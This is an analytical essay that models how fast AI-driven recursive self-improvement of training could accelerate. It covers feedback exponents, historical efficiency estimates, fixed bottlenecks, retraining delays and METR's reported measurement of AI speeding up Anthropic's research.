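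A simple experiment could measure how much self-awareness adds. Researchers would give copies of one model the same training code, records and budget, then tell half of them that the code trains their own successor and the other half that it trains an unrelated model. Any lasting difference in how well the two groups improved the training would show the effect of believing that the system is one's own. If both groups did equally well, the useful knowledge would be about how training works, regardless of which model is being trained.

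## How sharply could training speed up once a system can plan its own improvement?

A system that can plan gets more improvement from each trial. This speeds up training, which leaves time for more trials. Whether this feedback grows or fades depends on how quickly good changes run out, as a simple model shows.

### A feedback model with one unknown

Let S be the speed of training, with S = 1 today, so that at S = 2 a run takes half as long. The model has three assumptions.

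1. Trials per day rise in proportion to S, because each trial is a training run.
2. Each successful trial raises the speed by the same percentage, and at the start the successes add up to 1 percent a day.
3. The chance that a trial helps falls as S⁻ᵏ, where k measures how fast good changes run out. (It has nothing to do with the k of a nuclear reactor.)

Multiplying the factors of the improvement rate gives a daily growth of 0.01 × S × S⁻ᵏ, as a fraction of the current speed. The speed itself therefore changes by

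dS/dt = 0.01 × S²⁻ᵏ per day.

| k | Chance of success once speed has doubled | Speed doubles | Speed quadruples | Speed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | day 50 | day 75 | infinite on day 100 |
| 1 | half | day 69 | day 139 | 38 times |
| 2 | a quarter | day 100 | day 300 | 4.7 times |
| 3 | an eighth | day 150 | day 750 | 2.9 times |

No real process reaches infinite speed, so in the case shown in the first row, something outside the model would have to stop the growth. At k = 1, speed doubles every 69 days. Each doubling takes less time than the last when k is below 1 and more time when k is above 1.

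The equation has no term for foresight, so any search, blind or planned, accelerates if k is below 1 and slows down if k is above 1. Premise 2 of the argument, that helpful changes grow rarer, isn't enough to show that training slows down. At k = 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the chance of success by 29 percent, yet the speed still goes to infinity on day 200.

### What planning changes

Suppose planning makes each trial ten times as productive, roughly as Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts did in Bansal and colleagues' test. Speed then grows by 10 percent on the first day, and each time in the table falls to a tenth of its value. With k = 2, speed has doubled by day 10 and quadrupled by day 30, so the second doubling still takes twice as long as the first.

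Planning can turn a slowdown into an acceleration only if it changes the exponent. This can happen if the planner improves as training does. If each doubling of S also doubles what the planner gets from a trial, a process with k = 2 behaves as if k were 1. But faster training improves the planner only if someone uses it to train a better one.

The other way is to find a new kind of change after the old kind runs out. Fable 5's result in the nanoGPT speedrun suggests how quickly one kind can run out. Its recipe became about 9 percent faster on the first day, then gained about 1.3 percent a day. Progress slowed this much even though the recipe was on average only 10 percent faster in the later period than in the first. Fitting the model to those two rates gives a k of about 20. At that value, doubling the speed would make helpful changes a million times rarer.

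Yet in the main nanoGPT contest, where entrants can change much more than the optimizer, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast, according to The Decoder. No search with a k of 20 could have reached that speedup. People must have kept finding new kinds of improvement, so we can infer little about the field as a whole from a k measured on one agent working through one set of ideas.

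In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that clears the low branches, where the easy improvements are, saves a lot of work at first. Planning would matter far more if it also let agents make the harder improvements, which Prime Intellect's agents never managed.

### Estimating k from history

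The value of k can be estimated roughly from the history of AI research. Suppose research effort and training efficiency both triple every year. Efficiency is then growing at a steady rate, so the tripled effort must be making up for a chance of success that falls to a third each year. The chance of success falls by the same factor as efficiency rises, so k = 1. In general, k is the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of efficiency, both on a logarithmic scale.

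*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast training efficiency improves and assumes that effort roughly triples each year. The table converts these figures into values of k and shows what each would imply if speed again initially grew 1 percent a day.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | k | Speed quadruples | Speed goes to infinity |
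|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | pretraining, small models | 2.7 | day 567 | never |
| 2.5 times | pretraining, largest models | 1.2 | day 160 | never |
| 3 times | pretraining | 1.0 | day 139 | never |
| 3.5 times | all of training | 0.88 | day 127 | about day 810 |
| 10 times | all of training | 0.48 | day 99 | about day 190 |

The estimates fall on both sides of the dividing line, so history doesn't show whether a fully automated loop would accelerate. Even the two estimates that cover all of training differ enough to change the outcome from gradual to abrupt acceleration.

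In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) favor the view that progress would accelerate if AI systems could do every task in AI research, even on a fixed stock of chips. They conclude from evidence in several areas of computing that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. In image recognition, for example, the computation needed to run a system at a given accuracy halved about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017.

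A follow-up note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), gives a median guess that after full automation, software would have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubled. The number could be as low as two or higher than ten. In the feedback model it equals 1/(1 − k), so five doublings correspond to k = 0.8. With that value and a starting rate of 1 percent a day, the growth rate would take 250 days to double, and the speed would go to infinity on day 500.

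Five doublings multiply efficiency by 32, so if this median guess is right, even an accelerating loop would look like steady exponential growth for months.

### Work that doesn't get faster

The model also assumes that the number of trials rises in proportion to training speed. This fails if part of each trial, such as people checking the results, takes the same time however fast training becomes. Suppose that part initially takes a fifth of the trial. At twice the training speed, a trial takes 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6 of its old time, so the loop runs 1.67 times as many trials in the same period. At ten times the speed it runs 3.6 times as many, and it can never run more than five times as many.

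The fixed part removes the explosion at k = 0. On day 100, when the speed would otherwise have become infinite, it is 5.6 times its starting value, and its growth rate then approaches a constant 5 percent a day. At k = 1, the speed takes 364 days to rise tenfold, compared with 230 without the fixed part, and its growth eventually becomes close to linear. In the long run, a fixed part changes the shape of the curve in the same way as adding 1 to k.

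A planner could reduce the fixed part directly, such as by automating the checks or running many trials in parallel. Progress on this is uneven. In figures up to October 2026, OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed on their own in 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks that involve writing code to run finished models.

The same arithmetic applies inside the training process. Cunningham and colleagues consider two parts whose computing requirements add up, where AI can improve only one. If each part uses half the computation, cutting one part's use to almost nothing doubles overall efficiency, and then the gains stop. Some parts also have natural limits. For example, low-level chip code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates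 for a while and then stalls until AI starts to improve whatever is holding it back.

### How far fixed chips can go

Computing power could be the most important of these limits, because most of it already goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and experiments used the rest.

If progress depends on both ideas and experiments, speeding up only the thinking speeds up progress by a smaller factor. Suppose progress is proportional to the square root of research labour times the square root of computing power. Doubling progress with the same chips then takes four times the labour. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that if AI has doubled overall progress while speeding up only the research work, it must have sped up that work by much more than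 double.

Eth and Davidson reply that a fixed number of chips doesn't mean a fixed number of experiments. Better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs need less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. This is the feedback model's first assumption, and it is reasonable as long as researchers can learn what they need from models of the same ability. But a developer has to divide any efficiency gain between faster training and better models. A twofold gain lets it train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time.

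There may also be improvements that work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two formulas in an appendix. In the usual one, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. In the other, capability is T times the smaller of A and T. If A and T are both 10, both formulas give 100. Raising A to 1,000 lifts the first to 10,000 but leaves the second at 100, because there isn't enough computing power to use the better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that past progress has favoured large training runs, but add that researchers may have found improvements of this kind because computing power was growing, and might look for other kinds if it stopped growing.

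The number of chips can also grow, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for more of them, and more chips allow more trials. This feedback doesn't require the AI to have foresight, but data centres take time to build, and Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

### One run or many models

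A loop that improves the training code during a run could shorten that run. Suppose the run would take 90 days at today's speed, the improvements start at 1 percent a day, and each takes effect at once. The run then finishes in 59 days if k is 0, 64 if k is 1, 67 if k is 2 and 70 if k is 3. So it is hard to tell an explosive process from a fading one over a single run, although the difference would be clear over a year.

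Speeding up a training run also doesn't improve the system that planned the speedup. If that system is a language model, better planning has to wait until its successor is trained, unless the model can learn a great deal while running. Forethought estimates that training a leading model takes about three months, so the need to retrain might seem to rule out a fast acceleration.

Forethought's basic analysis finds that the need to retrain models slows an intelligence explosion but doesn't prevent it. In the median case, five doublings of software efficiency double the speed of research. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the developer must also halve the time each training run takes, which uses a sixth doubling. In the feedback model, that moves the explosion from day 500 to day 600. Retraining matters more when progress would otherwise be extremely fast. If one doubling were enough without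 retraining, two would be needed with it, which moves the explosion from day 100 to day 200.

A more detailed simulation in the same note gives much longer delays. It starts when AI fully automates AI research, with software efficiency doubling about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before the equations reach infinity.

| Doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
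|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The two analyses differ because the first assumes that developers shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. In the simulation, full automation arrives while runs still take 30 or 100 days. Retraining is therefore a bigger obstacle to a sudden jump than to a gradual acceleration. Both analyses assume that a developer can shorten a run by spreading it over enough chips. Some improvements, such as better prompts, better tools and code that runs the model more efficiently, take effect without retraining.

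In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) treats the delay between models as the main limit on speed. He defines a reproduction number as how strongly AI ability feeds back into research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one model to the next if this number is above 1 and fades if it is below, as with k in a nuclear reactor.

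More chips or researchers speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, much as a better planner shortened every time in the feedback model without changing k. The length of the development cycle also limits the speed, because the effect of an improvement can grow at most by a factor of the reproduction number in each cycle, however fast research becomes. If that number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can at most double every six months.

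Burtsev simulates feedback of several strengths, each with a half-year cycle. In his model, progress gets harder as AI approaches the limit of the current approach to research. He places "AGI" halfway to that limit and superintelligence 80 percent of the way there. The first column of the table follows from his formula.

| Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
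|---|---|---|
| no feedback | 24 | 72 |
| 0.2 | 21 | 53 |
| 1.1 | 13 | 12 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev set the first row to match surveys in which experts expect AGI around 2050, and he chose the feedback strengths to produce different kinds of outcome, so the figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. Feedback too weak to sustain itself saves 22 years in total. Stronger feedback shortens the second stage far more than the first, so a moderate change in when AGI arrives could come with a much larger change in how long the next stage takes.

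In every row with a number above 1, the self-amplifying period ends because the remaining improvements get too hard. A new architecture or training method could raise the limit and start another such period.

Feedback can also run between companies. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to another 0.6 of a unit there and 0.5 at its rival, which copies or builds on it. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but together each unit leads to 1.1 more.

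### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback would have to become stronger for progress to accelerate by itself. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

They estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain.

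The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably too high. On the other hand, 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

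Feedback below the threshold, though too weak to sustain an acceleration, could still more than double the speed of progress. In the paper's model, doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point raises research effort by 9 percent, effort rises by just under half, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration needs it to double. The strength of the feedback is then about 0.56, and the threshold is 1. If it stayed at 0.56, progress would settle at 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the pace that growth in people and chips alone could support.

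METR reported a speed-up of about this size in November 2026, after studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

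Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR doesn't think they explain why it has lasted.

If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then without AI the pace would have been 1.2 times what it was before. AI therefore made progress about 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Anthropic plans to take extra precautions when its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and said in August that it hadn't reached that point. METR's central estimate of AI's contribution is slightly below that threshold, and the top of its range is slightly above it.

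METR's result doesn't show whether the loop has become self-sustaining. A steady feedback strength of 0.4 would be enough to produce a 1.67-fold gain, but Burtsev points out that a loop that has only just crossed the threshold looks much like ordinary acceleration.

The evidence has other weaknesses. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before a planned public share sale and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. According to Rodriguez, METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The measurements also come from tasks that are easy to score. AI might speed up progress on those tasks but not on abilities that are harder to test. Cunningham and colleagues include this possibility in their model.

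The companies' own statements differ. In May, Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, said in *Import AI 458* that AI systems were likely to improve much faster than people expect. That month he also gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. In its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company rated the risk from automated AI research as low because the model remained well below the ability of Anthropic's human researchers and engineers.

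Google's leaders have also begun to describe the feedback as already happening. *2027*, a post on the personal blog therandomarchivist, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". It also reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai expects RSI to speed up Google's work further over the next year. OpenAI, by contrast, said in its latest update that people remain central to its research.

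Outside forecasters were more cautious before these measurements. In an August 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. The median forecaster with a strong track record gave 8 percent. Naam (2026) still made a sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September 2026, but that was more than a month before METR's report.

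Repeating METR's measurement on later models would help settle the question. If the feedback holds at 0.4, AI's contribution will level off at about 1.67 times. If it has risen above 1 and stays there, each new model will raise the contribution further, and a longer development cycle would only put more time between increases.
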